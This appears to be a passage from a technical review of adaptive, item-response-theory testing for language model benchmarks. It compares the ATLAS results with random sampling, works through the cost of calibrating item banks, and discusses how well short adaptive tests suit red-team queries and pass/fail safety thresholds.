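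The bank was least efficient for the strongest models because its questions were too easy for them. The questions have difficulties between −1.11 and 1.44, while OpenAI's o1, the top model in the study, had an ability of more than 2. Testing o1 took 73 questions, compared with 23 for models near the middle of the range. Models released since then would need still more questions.

Zheng and colleagues also report that the adaptive tests ranked all 38 models in the same order as the full bank. They attribute this to clear gaps between models, but 20 of the 37 neighbouring pairs in their results differ by at most 0.05 in ability. The typical difference between the adaptive and full estimates was 0.15. Errors of that size should have swapped many of these pairs, so the perfect ranking is hard to accept without further checks.

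ATLAS also stops at a target precision, but its calibration used far more language models than the other experiments did, between 3,467 and 4,680 for each of five benchmarks. Its response model includes a chance of guessing right. ATLAS picks each question at random from the five most informative so that it doesn't keep using the same ones. Each test has between 30 and 500 questions.

| Benchmark | Average questions, ATLAS | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, 100 random questions |
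|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 |
| ARC | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 |
| GSM8K | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 |

*Average absolute difference from the ability estimated with the whole bank, with a target standard error of 0.1.*

ATLAS matched or beat 100 random questions on every benchmark while using fewer questions. It did less well at recovering the ordinary percentage score. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, its error was 3.9 points, compared with 2.6 for the 100 random questions.

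The ability errors also give a rough check on the program's reported precision. Its standard error is the usual Cramér-Rao formula with the estimate plugged in. If errors were normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, their average size would be 0.08. The actual average was close to that or lower on two benchmarks and nearly twice as large on the other three. The response model may not be the only cause of the larger errors, because some tests may have reached the 500-question limit before their standard error fell to 0.1, and the whole-bank estimates used a different statistical method. Still, an evaluator who trusted the reported precision would often have been overconfident.

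The error also grew for newer models. When ATLAS used only models released before May 2024 to calibrate the ARC questions, its error in estimating later models' ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 in the ordinary test. Holding out all the models of one family, Mixtral, raised the error only to 0.091. Ling and colleagues similarly warn that methods that learn from earlier models' answers may lose their advantage if new models are much stronger, and that random sampling can remain competitive.

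### The cost of calibration

Adaptive selection needs item parameters and random sampling doesn't, so a fair comparison has to include the work of estimating them. Most of these studies avoided much of that work by using existing data. Hofmann and colleagues and the ATLAS study used public leaderboard results, Meta already had results from its developers' routine runs, and the medical bank came from a national examination. Four of the six safety benchmarks also had public results. Krumdick and colleagues collected their own data, about 7.1 million answers.

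Calibration can be cheap for multiple-choice questions. Spagliardi and colleagues ran 29 models on SafetyBench and the WMDP biology questions for about $100, or about $3.45 per model, so shortening these two tests can't save much money. Shortening agent tests saves more, but calibrating them also costs more because each run is more expensive.

Suppose an evaluator has 300 private hacking tasks that cost $48 per run and calibrates them on 100 earlier models. Calibration takes 30,000 runs and costs $1.44 million. If adaptive selection then needs 60 tasks where random sampling would need 100, it saves $1,920 per tested model, so the evaluator would have to test 750 models to recover the calibration cost. With only 14 calibration runs per task, as in Meta's smallest sample, that number falls to 105 models, but 14 runs are far too few to estimate the tasks' discriminations reliably.

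The calculation changes if earlier models have to take the whole bank anyway, for example so that the evaluator can compare them with the new one. The evaluator can then use their answers to calibrate the bank without further testing. Calibration can also help place the cut score on the ability scale, which random sampling doesn't do. But an evaluator who expects to test only a few models with expensive tasks will usually do better with a random or simply stratified sample. Kher and colleagues' method of repeated sampling, which needs no calibrated bank, is another option.

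### What the experiments say about red-team queries

None of the six experiments chooses red-team queries by minimising a posterior Cramér-Rao bound. Several use closely related criteria (Lord's rule, D-optimality and V-optimality), but as applied here, these rely on the current estimate instead of averaging over the posterior. The difference matters most in the first few queries, which include all six questions behind the AIR-Bench result. The experiments don't show whether a posterior bound or expected information gain would have done better there.

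The safety study is closest to red-teaming in subject, because its benchmarks include harmful requests and adversarial dialogues. Like most of the other experiments, it used stored answers to fixed prompts. Replaying stored answers is a sound way to compare selection rules when each question stands alone, but it can't test an attack that reacts to the model's last reply, because the attack's new prompts have no stored answers. Border Input Tracking did run on live commercial models, but only to detect changes in them.

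No experiment measured how often a short test puts a model on the wrong side of a threshold, which She and Lin list as a limit of their study. We can estimate this roughly from their average errors if we assume the errors are normal and unbiased. If a version of the agent has a full score one percentage point above the required pass rate, the best adaptive test with 200 questions would wrongly fail it about 22% of the time, and random sampling about 33%. For a version two points above, the rates would be about 6% and 19%.

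Researchers could measure this directly with answers they already have. They would set a cutoff on an existing bank of capability tasks, replay 60-query tests under each selection rule, and count how often the decision differs from the one based on the whole bank. The tested models should be newer and stronger than those used for calibration, as they are when evaluators test frontier models. The comparison with the posterior bound would have to use the whole-bank estimate in place of the true ability, so the bank needs to be much larger than 60 tasks.
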